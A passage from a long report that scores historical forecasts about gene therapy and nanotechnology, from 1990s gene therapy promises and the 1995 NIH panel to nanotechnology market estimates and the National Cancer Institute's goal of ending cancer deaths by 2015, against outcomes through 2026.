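| Genomics-based health care the norm | Collins, about 2001 | 2030 | Payoff | Not yet due |
| Average lifespan of 90 years | Collins, 2001 | 2030 | Payoff | Not yet due |
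| Most diseases' treatment revolutionized | Clinton, 2000 | No date | Payoff | Cannot be scored |
| Cancer deaths at zero | Venter, 2000 | "Our lifetimes" | Payoff | Cannot be scored (possibility) |

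## What did early gene therapy promise, and what came of it?

Doctors tried gene therapy, which gives a patient's cells working genes, long before the first approved trial began in September 1990. Around 1970 the American physician Stanfield Rogers and a German paediatrician treated two sisters who lacked an enzyme. They injected them with a rabbit virus that Rogers thought carried the gene for the enzyme, but it had no effect. In 1978 the biologist David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, wrote that doctors might try altering patients' blood-forming cells "within the next five years" (reprinted in *A Look to Future Directions in Gene Therapy Research for Monogenic Diseases*). Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried this on two patients in 1980 without his university's approval, and it did not work.

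W. French Anderson, the NIH physician who ran the 1990 trial, became the field's best-known forecaster.

### How it works, and where it went wrong

Gene therapy has four steps, and in the 1990s researchers had trouble with all of them. They start by making a working copy of the gene and deciding which cells need it. For haemophilia, in which the blood lacks a clotting protein, skin or muscle cells might do, as long as they release the protein into the bloodstream. Sickle cell disease is harder, because the gene has to work in developing red blood cells and in exactly the right amount. For cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with mucus, nobody knew which lung cells needed the gene, or how many of them. According to *Is Cystic Fibrosis Genetic Medicine's Canary?* (Lindee and Mueller, 2011), this was the most important problem NIH reviewers found when they considered the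 first three cystic fibrosis trials in December 1992, but they approved all three.

Researchers then load the gene into a vector, a carrier that can get DNA into cells. Most vectors are viruses in which the therapeutic gene replaces the genes the virus needs to multiply. Retroviruses were the usual choice in the early 1990s. They splice the gene into the cell's chromosomes, so all the cell's descendants inherit it. But the ones then in use worked only in dividing cells and inserted the gene at unpredictable places. Adenoviruses, which cause colds, can enter many more kinds of cell, but their genes do not join the chromosomes, so the effect fades. The immune system also attacks these viruses. Fatty particles called liposomes provoked less of an immune reaction but delivered far fewer genes.

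The vector must next reach enough of the right cells. Doctors can remove cells, treat them in the laboratory and return them, or put the vector straight into the body. When one laboratory tested cystic fibrosis vectors, only about 1% of the cells lining the airways made much of the missing protein.

Finally, the gene has to keep producing its protein for years. Inder Verma, a biologist at the Salk Institute in California, put a clotting gene into cells that then made the protein indefinitely in a dish, but the cells stopped making it as soon as he returned them to mice. Many years later, he told the historian Horace Judson that "we still really have no idea" why, as reported in MIT Technology Review's *The Glimmering Promise of Gene Therapy*.

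### The promises of the 1990s

Anderson's 1990 trial involved two girls whose immune systems failed because they lacked the enzyme adenosine deaminase (ADA). His team removed some of their T cells, a type of white blood cell, used a mouse retrovirus to add the ADA gene, and returned the cells. He announced that the girls had been cured. In September 1994 he brought one of them, aged eight, to a committee of the House of Representatives, whose chairman reportedly called her "living proof that a miracle has occurred".

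But both girls had been receiving injections of the missing enzyme throughout, so their good health could not show that the gene worked. In 1995, Anderson's team published data showing that one girl still had many T cells with the new gene, though the other had very few. Verma's claim that the treated cells never made the enzyme is therefore too harsh.

In September 1995 Anderson forecast in Scientific American that within 20 years doctors would regularly use gene therapy to treat, and even cure, many ailments. He did not think existing methods would be enough. That summer he told an industry conference that medicine needed genes that doctors could simply inject and that would find the right cells and produce the right amount of protein. BioWorld (1995) reported that this was "decades" away.

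He made a bolder forecast in 2003, when Time magazine marked 50 years since the discovery of DNA's structure. He said there would be a gene-based treatment for essentially every disease by 2053. In the same issue, Baltimore said doctors would treat disease with cells, "either genetically engineered or natural" (TIME (2003)).

Expectations were highest for cystic fibrosis. After the gene's discovery in 1989, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and the NIH together put more than $50 million into gene therapy for the disease. In April 1993 Ronald Crystal, an American lung specialist, gave the first dose to a 23-year-old man and kept the syringe as a historical artefact. In September 1994 Bob Williamson, a geneticist at St Mary's Hospital Medical School in London, said that gene therapy would be a routine treatment for cystic fibrosis within five years, according to The Independent's *Gene therapy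 to treat cystic fibrosis* (1994).

Williamson also thought that doctors would use neither of the two vectors then in trials. His forecast therefore required researchers to invent a new vector, test it in animals and patients, get it approved and bring it into ordinary clinics, all by September 1999. The trials of the time could hardly show whether a treatment worked. Many relied on the voltage across the lining of the nose, which did not track how well patients' lungs functioned. By 1996, Lindee and Mueller write, researchers and doctors were giving up the idea of a quick cure.

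### The panel of 1995

Harold Varmus, the director of the NIH, had by then begun to doubt the quality of the research the agency was funding. In May 1995 he appointed a panel under Stuart Orkin of Harvard Medical School and Arno Motulsky of the University of Washington, which reported on 7 December. The field had grown quickly. According to the panel, the NIH had approved 106 trial protocols by June 1995, and 597 people had received genes. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on the research, and companies were probably spending more.

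*Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) concluded that no trial had proved that gene therapy helped patients. Most of the trials were small experiments with no control group, and many did not measure how many cells had taken up the gene. Researchers had not yet permanently corrected an inherited disease in any animal by treating its body cells. The panel blamed scientists and their sponsors, in universities, government and industry, for "overselling" their results. It worried that people with cystic fibrosis might neglect the care of their lungs while they waited for a cure, and that couples might decide to have children because they expected one.

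The panel wanted more basic research on vectors and disease, but no dedicated funding for gene therapy. It unanimously considered the long-term potential extraordinary and compared success in gene therapy to the introduction of antibiotics and vaccines. It gave no date, and that caution has held up well. "We cannot predict when the clinical benefits of gene therapy will be realized", it wrote, noting that bone marrow and organ transplants had taken more than two decades to succeed, with frequent failures along the way.

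Some people in industry accepted much of the criticism. Alan Smith, a senior executive at the biotechnology company Genzyme, said that hyping the field didn't help, but that a business has to raise money and "hype wouldn't be unheard of" (Brown, in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*). The NIH cancelled its next review meeting, in March 1996, because nobody had submitted a proposal that needed public review.

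Even so, the trials continued. Russell (1997), in *Science, medicine, and the future*, counted more than 2,000 patients, only a handful of whom had benefited, all with rare conditions. Morgan and Blaese (1999), in *Gene therapy*, counted more than 3,000. Blaese had worked on the ADA trial with Anderson, and he and Morgan conceded that early talk of a quick revolution had "clearly been wrong".

### A death and five leukaemias

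Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. A strict diet and pills kept him well. He volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, directed by James Wilson. The trial tested the safety of a treatment meant for newborns and could not have been expected to cure him. Eighteen patients received rising doses of an adenovirus carrying the missing gene. On 13 September 1999 doctors put 38 trillion virus particles, the largest dose, into the artery that supplies his liver. He died four days later after a violent immune reaction, the first death that doctors attributed directly to gene therapy.

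The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that Wilson's team could not prove that any volunteer had met the criteria for the trial. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar but stronger treatment. Wilson also owned shares in a company that supplied much of his institute's budget, though it had not paid for this trial. In January 2000 the FDA halted all the institute's gene therapy trials, and in 2005 Wilson agreed not to lead any FDA-regulated trial for five years.

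In 1996 Wilson expected "a fairly productive era, primarily focused on basic research" (Kreeger, in *Pioneer James Wilson Reflects On Gene Therapy's Hopes, Hype*). Writing in the journal Science in 2009, he warned stem cell researchers not to repeat gene therapy's mistakes. He wrote that a simple and appealing theory, desperate patients and uncritical news coverage had pushed trials ahead of the science.

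The first convincing success came from doctors outside the field. Alain Fischer, a specialist in immune diseases at the Necker hospital in Paris, worked on SCID-X1, a form of severe combined immunodeficiency that kills boys in infancy because they cannot make T cells. He chose it because treatment could work even with a poor vector. The missing gene helps T cells survive and multiply, so a few corrected cells could produce a whole population, and T cells can live for decades. Between 1999 and 2002 his team treated ten children, and nine gained working immune systems. In February 2000 Theodore Friedmann, one of the field's founders, told a scientific meeting that gene therapy was "on the verge of therapeutic efficacy", and cited the French children as his best evidence.

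Three of the ten then developed a disease like leukaemia, and one of them died. Of the 20 children in the SCID-X1 trials, five developed leukaemia, according to *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine*, a 2025 review. The retrovirus had inserted the new gene next to *LMO2* and switched on *LMO2*, which can cause cancer when it is too active. Inserting the new gene into the chromosomes made the treatment last, but it also caused cancer in some of the children.

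Money for gene therapy became scarce. Avigen pulled out of a haemophilia trial in 2004 after two of seven patients had slightly raised liver enzymes. David Bodine, a gene therapy researcher at the NIH, told Xconomy (*David M. Bodine Q&A*, 2009) that NIH funding for gene therapy had been flat at about $264 million for five years, with only $16 million for clinical trials, and that a lack of venture capital was holding back promising treatments. *Regulatory Pathway for Cell and Gene Therapies in the United States* (Modina, Ruggles and Makower, 2024) reports that companies and researchers eventually gave up 96% of the cell and gene therapy programmes for which they had asked the FDA between 1989 and 1999 for permission to begin trials. These programmes lasted 8.6 years on average.

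Bodine also predicted that the first American approval would be for a cancer, and that the FDA would "probably never" approve a gene therapy for an immune deficiency, because these diseases were too rare for a company to bother with. He was right about cancer, but the FDA approved gene therapies for two immune deficiencies, in 2025 and 2026.

### New vectors and the first approvals

Researchers spent these years on the problems the panel had listed. They built retroviral vectors without the strong switches that had turned on *LMO2*. Many of these vectors were made from HIV, which can enter cells that are not dividing. For treatment inside the body, researchers turned to the adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus that causes no known disease and provokes a weaker immune reaction than an adenovirus. Wilson's laboratory, barred from trials, found several natural types of AAV that reach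 the liver, muscles or brain well, and companies have used them in many later treatments.

China was the first country to approve a gene therapy, Gendicine, for head and neck cancer. Most accounts date the approval to 2003, though Citeline's *Gene, Cell, & RNA Therapy Landscape Report* (2026) gives 2004. Europe followed in 2012 with Glybera, for an extremely rare disorder of fat metabolism. Which US approval came first depends on the definition of gene therapy. Citeline counts Imlygic, a modified herpes virus for melanoma, which the FDA approved in 2015. The FDA called Kymriah the first in August 2017. Kymriah is a CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's T cells, add a gene that makes them attack cancerous blood cells, and return them. That December the FDA approved Luxturna, an AAV treatment for an inherited form of blindness, which is closer to what Anderson and his colleagues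 had imagined.

By September 2015, when Anderson's 20 years ran out, regulators had approved about half a dozen gene therapies worldwide, and doctors rarely used them. The 2015 review *Gene therapy* described several treatments that had helped patients in clinical trials.

### The FDA's forecast for 2025

By 2019 the optimism had returned. On 15 January Scott Gottlieb, the FDA's commissioner, and Peter Marks, who ran its centre for biological medicines, predicted that by 2025 the agency would be approving 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year. The statement was worded as a prediction, although Modina and colleagues call it a goal. It was close to an outside view, because they based it on the number of products in trials and the usual success rate of such products.

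Approvals rose from two in 2020 to nine in 2024, then fell to six in 2025, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Q1 2026 Sector Snapshot* (2026). Marden and Cho (2025), in *Cell & Gene Therapies*, counted eight in 2024 and thought the FDA was poised to reach its target. But since the start of 2025 the agency has turned down 42% of the products it has ruled on, compared with 18% in the previous five years. The Alliance, which represents the industry, says the FDA changed its evidence requirements after agreeing on them with companies.

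This year will probably fall short too. The FDA approved two new gene therapies in the first half of 2026, and the Alliance listed five other cell and gene therapies with decision dates between July and December. If the FDA approved all five, the total would be seven.

### Where gene therapy stood in 2026

By mid-2026 regulators around the world had approved 46 gene therapies, counting genetically modified cells, according to Citeline's *Q2 2026 Gene, Cell + RNA Therapy Landscape Report* (2026). The report's table names 45 of them, of which only five date from before 2016 and 14 are from 2025 or the first half of 2026. Another 2,217 were in development, according to the publisher's summary page for the report.

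Twenty-four of the 45 treat cancer, mostly blood cancers. Another 17 treat about 15 inherited diseases, including sickle cell disease, both main types of haemophilia, spinal muscular atrophy and, since April 2026, a form of deafness. The remaining four treat blocked arteries in the legs, an eye disease and growths in the airway. None treats heart disease, diabetes or Alzheimer's.

No gene therapy has been approved for cystic fibrosis either. In the largest trial, held in Britain, patients inhaled a working copy of the affected gene in fatty particles once a month for a year. In 2015 the organizers reported that treated patients' lung function was about 4 percentage points better than that of patients on a placebo, less than a third of the gain from the three-drug combination approved in 2019. Most approved gene therapies use cells that doctors can take out of the body, or target organs that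 a vector reaches easily, such as the eye and the liver. The lungs are harder to reach because they have evolved to keep viruses out.

Most gene therapy patients have cancer. The three best-selling CAR-T products earned $4.7 billion in 2025, according to the Alliance. At roughly $500,000 per patient, that is about 9,000 patients, compared with the two million or so Americans diagnosed with cancer each year. Zolgensma, the treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, earned $1.2 billion. Its US list price is more than $2 million, so it probably reached fewer than a thousand children.

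Approval has not guaranteed that patients get a treatment. The maker of Glybera let the drug's European licence lapse in 2017, after selling the treatment for a single patient at about €1 million. The American company bluebird bio withdrew its treatments for beta thalassaemia and a brain disease from Europe in 2021 after failing to agree on prices with governments. Pfizer dropped its haemophilia B therapy in February 2025, less than a year after the FDA approved it.

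In 2013, Scientific American's *Gene Therapies Will Cure Many a Disease* described a future in which regulators had approved gene therapies for more than 1,200 single-gene disorders by 2063. The scenario included a haemophilia B treatment that arrived in 2016 and cost $30,000, but the actual treatment arrived in 2022 and cost $3.5 million.

Patients have also continued to die. Three boys died in 2020 in a trial of an AAV treatment for a rare muscle disease, and a fourth died in 2021. Yet according to *Curative gene therapies for rare diseases*, a 2020 review, serious setbacks had become scarce. In 2025 two teenagers died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an approved AAV treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the FDA later restricted it to patients who can still walk. Muscle makes up so much of the body that treatments for muscle diseases need very large doses. A 50-kilogram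 teenager gets well over a hundred times as many particles of Elevidys as Gelsinger got of his adenovirus. In 2018 Wilson's laboratory had reported severe poisoning in monkeys and piglets at similar doses of AAV.

Gene editing, which changes a patient's own DNA instead of adding a gene, has since produced the first gene-editing treatment designed for one person. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a disorder of the same family as Gelsinger's, in which ammonia builds up in the blood. Doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania designed an editor to correct a single wrong letter in his DNA, and used fatty particles to carry the instructions for it to his liver. They gave him the first dose in February 2025, about six months after his diagnosis. He could then eat more protein and needed less medicine. Because only one patient was treated and there was no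 comparison, doctors cannot say how much of his progress came from the editing, or how long it will last.

In March 2026 the same institutions published a version that they could adapt to other babies' mutations by changing one part, but said the FDA's manufacturing requirements were still hard to meet. a16z, an investment firm, has suggested that regulators certify centres to design such treatments instead of approving each one. Also in March 2026, the company Ultragenyx reported that an AAV gene therapy lowered ammonia levels in a placebo-controlled trial of patients with OTC deficiency, the disease Gelsinger had.

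Enthusiasts still attach dates to their forecasts. Paula Cannon, a gene therapy researcher at the University of Southern California, predicted in August 2026 that in five years many people would be cured of sickle cell disease and the treatment would "begin to feel mundane" (Cannon (2026), in *Reflecting on the evolution of gene therapy*).

### Scoring the promises

Anderson's 1995 forecast is the hardest to judge. By the end of 2023, doctors were regularly using CAR-T therapies against several blood cancers, and regulators had approved gene therapies for about a dozen inherited diseases. Some of these treatments cure patients, and a dozen or more diseases seems enough for "many ailments", so the table lists the forecast as met eight years late. A stricter reader could call it partly met, because nearly all the diseases are rare.

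The FDA's forecast is also a borderline case. The six approvals in 2025 were exactly halfway between the two in 2020 and the 10 at the lower end of the forecast, just enough for a rating of "partly met". Bodine forecast "never", so a single approval was enough to prove him wrong, even though he gave no date. Drell and Adamson's forecast of several hundred curable diseases by 2020 appears only in the genome table, to avoid counting it twice. Gene therapy now treats about 15 inherited diseases and does not cure all of them.

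| Statement | Speaker and date | Due | About | Mark and lag in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy tried on people | Baltimore, 1978 | 1983 | Tool | Cannot be scored (possibility; Cline tried it in 1980) |
| Routine treatment for cystic fibrosis | Williamson, 1994 | September 1999 | Payoff | Not met (27 years so far) |
| Regular treatment, and even cure, of many ailments | Anderson, 1995 | September 2015 | Payoff | Met late (about 2023, a lag of 8 years) |
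| Gene therapy "on the verge" of working | Friedmann, 2000 | No date | Payoff | Cannot be scored |
| A gene-based treatment for essentially every disease | Anderson, 2003 | 2053 | Payoff | Not yet due |
| Probably no US approval, ever, for an immune deficiency | Bodine, 2009 | Never | Availability | Not met (wrong since 2025) |
| Haemophilia B treatment for $30,000 | Scientific American, 2013 | 2016 | Payoff | Cannot be scored (scenario; a treatment came 6 years later at $3.5 million) |
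| 10 to 20 US approvals of cell and gene therapies a year | Gottlieb and Marks, 2019 | 2025 | Availability | Partly met (six in 2025; nearly 1 year so far) |
| Sickle cell cures common enough to feel mundane | Cannon, 2026 | August 2031 | Payoff | Not yet due |

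## What did the national nanotechnology initiatives promise, and what came of them?

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. The US programme defines nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications" (Roco, 2023, *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*). Matter can behave differently at that size because a large share of its atoms lie on the surface and quantum effects become noticeable. A crystal of cadmium selenide, for example, glows blue when about 2 nanometres across and red at about 6. Because the definition depends mostly on size, it covers sunscreens, computer chips and cancer drugs.

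Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, proposed the programme to White House officials in March 1999 and led it in its early years. President Clinton announced it at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000, five months before he announced the draft human genome. He asked Congress to raise federal spending on nanotechnology from $270 million to about $500 million a year. By 2023, total spending under the programme had reached about $40 billion.

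That total is less exact than it looks, because the National Nanotechnology Initiative has no budget of its own. More than two dozen agencies report how much of their research spending they count as nanotechnology, and the initiative adds up the amounts, according to Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013). Some of the money would probably have gone to chemists and materials scientists without the initiative.

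The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* calls the American initiative the world's first national nanotechnology programme. Japan announced a programme in April 2001, South Korea in July 2001, the European Community in March 2002, Germany in May 2002, and China and Taiwan at about the same time or later that year. By Roco's count, about 80 countries had some nanotechnology activity by 2005.

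Russia started later and set an exact target. In 2007 the government founded a state corporation, later called Rusnano, with 130 billion roubles to invest in nanotechnology companies. A 2008 government programme aimed for annual Russian sales of nanotechnology products to reach 900 billion roubles by 2015, with a third coming from companies that Rusnano had backed. Official statistics put 2015 sales above 1 trillion roubles, and Anatoly Chubais, who ran Rusnano from 2008 to 2020, declared the target met. But consumer prices had doubled since 2007, so the 900 billion was worth only about 450 billion in 2007 roubles. The statistics also counted the full price of goods that merely contained something nanoscale.

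Rusnano itself did badly. In 2011 Chubais showed Vladimir Putin a flexible plastic tablet computer meant for Russian schools, but the schools never received it. In late 2021 the company told its bondholders that it could not pay all its debts. Russia reached its national sales target while the company created to achieve it was failing, which is a reason to be wary of sales figures as a measure of success.

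### The examples of 2000

The White House chose a handful of vivid examples to explain the American programme to the public. The White House's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), a fact sheet issued on the day of the speech, lists seven "potential breakthroughs that may be possible":

- Fitting the entire contents of the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube, by storing a thousand times as much on the same surface.
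- Building materials and products up from atoms and molecules, with less waste and pollution.
- Materials ten times stronger than steel at a fraction of the weight, for vehicles of all kinds.
- Making computer chips faster and more efficient "by factors of millions".
- Finding cancerous cells with nanoscale contrast agents, substances that make tissue stand out on a scan, and delivering drugs and genes to chosen organs.
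- Removing the finest contaminants from water and air.
- Doubling the energy efficiency of solar cells.

Clinton's *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California* (2000) used three of these examples, introduced with "Just imagine". The speech made the cancer example bolder, describing the detection of tumours "only a few cells in size". Clinton added that "some of these research goals will take 20 or more years to achieve", where the fact sheet has "many" instead of "some" and "may" instead of "will". That July the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), the programme's implementation plan, said the same breakthroughs could bring large benefits "if one day realized".

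These are carefully hedged goals, and they are hard to score because "20 or more years" has no latest date. Under a literal reading of the warning, no example can ever be late, so a tally would contain only successes. The table at the end of this section therefore uses January 2020, 20 years after the speech, as the due date for all seven examples, and lists them separately from the forecasts. A reader who takes "or more" literally can read "not met" as "still open".

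Computer memory has done best. In 2000 a flash memory chip held roughly 4 million bits on each square millimetre. By 2020 the densest chips held more than 6 billion, well over a thousand times as many, and they now hold around 20 billion. Manufacturers first shrank the memory cells and then, from 2013, stacked them in layers, which now number in the hundreds. A memory card the size of a fingernail that holds 1 terabyte (a trillion bytes) went on sale in 2019. People in 2000 usually put the text of the Library's books at about 10 terabytes, so ten of these cards would hold it and take up less room than a sugar cube.

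The Library also has films, maps, photographs and sound recordings. In 1997 the computer scientist Michael Lesk estimated that digitizing everything would take about 3,000 terabytes. Even on today's memory cards, that much data would fill a large mug. But the White House wrote of "multi-terabit" memory, so it evidently meant only the text, and in that case the goal was met on time.

The hope of doubling the efficiency of solar cells came closer to being met. Commercial panels turned about 13% of sunlight into electricity in the early 2000s, and new ones manage about 23%, an increase of roughly three-quarters. Laboratory cells had less room to improve, because the best silicon cell in 2000 was already close to 25% efficient and the theoretical limit for silicon is about 29%. Cells that stack a second material, perovskite, on top of the silicon have reached nearly 35%. In a sense, doubling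 efficiency was also the wrong goal, because the price of solar panels per watt has fallen by more than 95% since 2000, and that has done far more to spread them.

The steel example was half true when Clinton gave it. A week after the speech, Min-Feng Yu and colleagues reported in Science that single carbon nanotubes (hollow threads of carbon a few nanometres or tens of nanometres wide) broke at tensile stresses of 11 to 63 gigapascals, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary structural steel. But the tubes still had to be made into a usable material. In 2018 a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing made bundles a few centimetres long that withstood more than 80 gigapascals, but the nanotube yarn that companies can make by the kilometre is weaker than good carbon fibre, because the tubes slide past each other. Nobody builds vehicles from this yarn. About half the weight of a Boeing 787 is composite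 material, but its carbon fibres are thousands of nanometres thick and the technology dates from the 1960s. Roco nevertheless includes carbon-reinforced parts when he puts the share of nanocomposites in aircraft at about 40% in 2020.

Computing improved enormously, but by far less than the forecast factor of "millions". A Pentium III, the standard desktop processor of January 2000, could do at most about 3 billion calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, does about 67 trillion of the same kind. That makes it some 20,000 times as fast, and it does about 600 times as many calculations per unit of electricity. Later chips are faster, but not by the further factor of 50 needed to reach a millionfold increase in speed.

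Two other goals, purifying water and building products up from atoms, had no measurable targets. Filters with nanometre-sized pores can remove viruses and many dissolved chemicals from water, but some plants already used such filters in 2000, and neither document sets a level of purity or a price. Chemists now grow quantum dots and other particles in bulk, but chip makers still carve most of their circuits out of larger pieces of material. Roco lists general methods for designing materials at the nanoscale among the objectives that researchers had not fully reached after 20 years.

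The remaining goal was to find tumours of a few cells. The cancer programme described below adopted an easier version and still missed it. Memory companies and solar manufacturers did most of the work on the two successful examples, and Physics Today noted in 2013 that it is hard to separate the advances the federal initiative caused from those that would have happened anyway.

### The trillion-dollar forecast

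The best-known forecast about nanotechnology, from a National Science Foundation workshop in 2000, is that it would be worth a trillion dollars by 2015. Roco (2001), in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, wrote that about $1 trillion of products a year would be "affected by nanotechnology" in 10 to 15 years, citing information from industry. In 2023 Roco reported that worldwide revenue had passed $1 trillion in 2013, two years early, reaching $1,190 billion, of which $284 billion was in the United States. He put the 2020 figure at about $3 trillion.

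The total relies on experts' judgments of what fraction of each industry's output depends on nanotechnology, and it counts that fraction of the industry's sales at full price. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, an article by Michael Berger, gives an example from the consulting firm Cientifica in which a $100 dose of a drug containing 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial adds $100 to the total. Berger also objects to a chart by another firm, Lux Research, that counted a Chevrolet Impala in full because one component contained nanoparticles. He compares this with the market for colour pigments, which was worth $2 billion to $3 billion a year in the United States, a figure that does not include the price of everything painted or printed.

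Computer chips count toward the total because of their feature size. Around 2003, chip makers began to sell chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres, and from then on those sales counted as nanotechnology. Chip makers had been shrinking features for decades and would have reached that size whatever it was called. Roco puts sales of such chips at $90 billion in 2010, or 27% of that year's total of $335 billion. The share was probably higher. His $90 billion is 60% of the $150 billion he takes as the whole chip industry's revenue, but the industry's own count of worldwide sales that year was nearly $300 billion. Applying his 60% to the larger figure gives about $180 billion, more than half the total. By 2020, chips were down to 12% of the total, and most of the rest was other goods counted at full price.

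Growth between Roco's figures is also uneven. Revenue rises by about 53% a year from 2010 to 2013, and by about 14% a year from 2013 to 2020. Had it grown after 2010 at the 25% a year he reports as the average, it would have been about $650 billion in 2013 and reached a trillion in 2015, as forecast. Revenue could really have tripled in three years, but a change in what the surveys counted would produce the same increase in the figures.

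The estimates of nanotechnology workers are calculated from revenue, so they are not separate evidence. Roco forecast 2 million workers by dividing $1 trillion by an assumed $500,000 of revenue per worker. The same calculation in the 2023 article gives 2.38 million workers for 2013, from $1,190 billion, and 6 million for 2020, from $3 trillion. Any error in the revenue figures carries over to the worker estimates in the same proportion. According to Nanowerk, Cientifica misquoted Roco's forecast as 200 million.

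In October 2004 Lux Research made a still larger forecast, predicting that products incorporating new kinds of nanotechnology would bring in $2.6 trillion in 2014, or 15% of the world's manufacturing output. *Nanotech Frontiers*, an article in the manufacturing trade magazine *Assembly*, gives the forecast's figures for earlier years as $13 billion in 2004 and $292 billion in 2009. Sales would have had to grow by 70% a year for ten years.

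A National Academies committee reviewed these numbers in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). The report notes that Lux had counted $158 billion of nanotechnology revenue for 2004, but that 92% of it came from established processes, such as making certain alloys, industrial catalysts and microchips. Lux had found only about 9,000 new nanotechnology jobs worldwide that year, most of them for researchers with doctorates. The committee could not verify the basis of the forecast.

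| Estimate | What it counts | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roco, looking back | Whole products that depend on nanotechnology | 2013 | $1,190 billion |
| Lux Research, forecast of 2004 | Whole products with new kinds of nanotechnology | 2014 | $2,600 billion |
| Cientifica, forecast quoted by Nanowerk | Whole products, including chips | 2015 | $2,950 billion |
| The same forecast | Whole products, without chips | 2015 | $1,500 billion |
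| Market report quoted by Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) | Nanomaterials, tools and devices only | 2015 | $26 billion |

The figure in the last row is less than 3% of the trillion, almost entirely because the two use different definitions. Cientifica's figures imply $1,450 billion for chips alone, about four times what the world's chip makers sold in 2015, so the figures must include the computers and telephones that the chips went into.

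The larger totals have some justification. Roco argues that the value of a nanoscale part is difficult to separate from the device it makes possible, and nobody would measure the importance of microelectronics by the price of silicon. His forecast also used the loose wording "affected by" from the beginning, so he did not relax the criterion later. But people would have bought cars, drugs and telephones anyway, so a total built from their full price can't show how much nanotechnology added. Under the scoring rule, the forecast was met on time by Roco's own count. If growth was steady between his figures for 2013 and 2020, the Lux forecast came true about five years late.

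Estimates of nanotechnology's role in medicine depend heavily on what is counted. Lux also forecast that new kinds of nanotechnology would be in 23% of drugs by 2014. In their 2016 review *Nanoparticle-Based Medicines*, Bobo and colleagues counted 51 FDA-approved nanomedicines, a few per cent of all approved drugs. Roco puts the share of pharmaceutical revenue affected by nanotechnology at about 15% in 2010 and 50% in 2020.

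Roco also forecast what kinds of products nanotechnology would yield. The National Research Council reproduces his scheme of four generations, which runs from coatings and other passive materials around 2001 to systems of designed molecules around 2015, in which each molecule would have its own structure and role. Researchers have built molecular machines of this kind in laboratories, and three of these researchers won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work, but no such products are in common use.

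### The plan to end cancer deaths by 2015

In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, a cancer surgeon who directed the National Cancer Institute, set the institute the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The institute's *Cancer Nanotechnology Plan* (2004) was one of his main means of reaching that goal. In its foreword he wrote that nanotechnology research would fairly soon produce the tools doctors needed "to eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015".

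The plan set milestones for its first three years and the following two in each of six areas: early detection, imaging, checking whether a treatment is working, drugs, prevention and research tools. Contractors would have deadlines and deliverables, as in defence research. The institute expected most of the work to lead, within five years, to "products in clinical trials or even in clinical use".

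The imaging target was the most exact. Scans at the time could find a tumour of about a billion cells, roughly a centimetre across. The institute wanted contrast agents that would reveal 100,000 cells, about half a millimetre across. This seemed possible because gadolinium, a metal used in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), gives a signal 50 times stronger when chemists attach it to a dendrimer, a branching nanoscale molecule. One particle can also carry many gadolinium ions along with a molecule that sticks to cancer cells. Researchers were to ask the FDA by July 2007 for permission to test such agents in people, and by July 2009 to finish the trials and apply for approval of the first agent.

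No agent that can do this has reached the market, more than 17 years after the second date. The most advanced candidate in 2004 was a less ambitious one, made of iron oxide particles that collect in healthy lymph nodes and darken them on an MRI scan, so that patches of cancer stay bright. In March 2005 the FDA's advisers voted against approving it for general use, and it has never gone on sale in the United States. Chest scans can detect lumps of 4 or 5 millimetres, but these contain tens of millions of cells, and the scans often cannot show whether they are cancer. Blood tests for tumour DNA sometimes reveal a relapse earlier, but not its location.

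Treatment went somewhat better. According to a National Cancer Institute fact sheet (2016), the institute's nanotechnology programme led to 17 clinical trials of eight treatments and more than 85 companies from 2005 to 2013. The National Nanotechnology Initiative later put the totals at 34 trials and 125 companies. In October 2015, ten weeks before the goal's deadline, the FDA approved Onivyde, which encloses a chemotherapy drug in fatty bubbles about 100 nanometres wide. In the trial behind the approval, patients with advanced pancreatic cancer who received it alongside standard drugs lived for a median of 6.1 months, compared with 4.2 months for those on the standard drugs alone. Doxil, the first drug of this type, dates from 1995, before either programme began.

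Scientists objected to the 2015 goal. In January 2006 Paul Nurse, a Nobel laureate who was then president of Rockefeller University, wrote that it could not be justified "even as a statement of aspiration", because scientists would lose the public's trust if the goal was missed. *As Von Eschenbach Prepares For New Assignment, 2015 Goal Faces Uncertainty* (Goldberg and Goldberg, 2006) describes how the director's language varied with his audience. On 6 March 2006, speaking as acting head of the FDA, he told a medical industry group that he "personally would like" a health system in 2015 in which nobody died of cancer. The next day the cancer institute published a strategic plan with 50 steps towards the goal, in which he wrote that the vision was "within our grasp". He had also cut the budgets of the institute's divisions by 5% in each of two years to pay for priorities that included nanotechnology.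 Later that year he left to run the FDA full time.

About 554,000 Americans died of cancer in 2004, the year of the nanotechnology plan, and about 596,000 in 2015. The American Cancer Society projected about 626,000 deaths for 2026. The number is rising because the population is growing and ageing. Adjusted for age, the death rate fell by about 15% between 2004 and 2015 and has continued to fall since, at much the same pace as before the plan. The plan's goal for cancer deaths was not even partly met.

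### How much of a dose reaches a tumour

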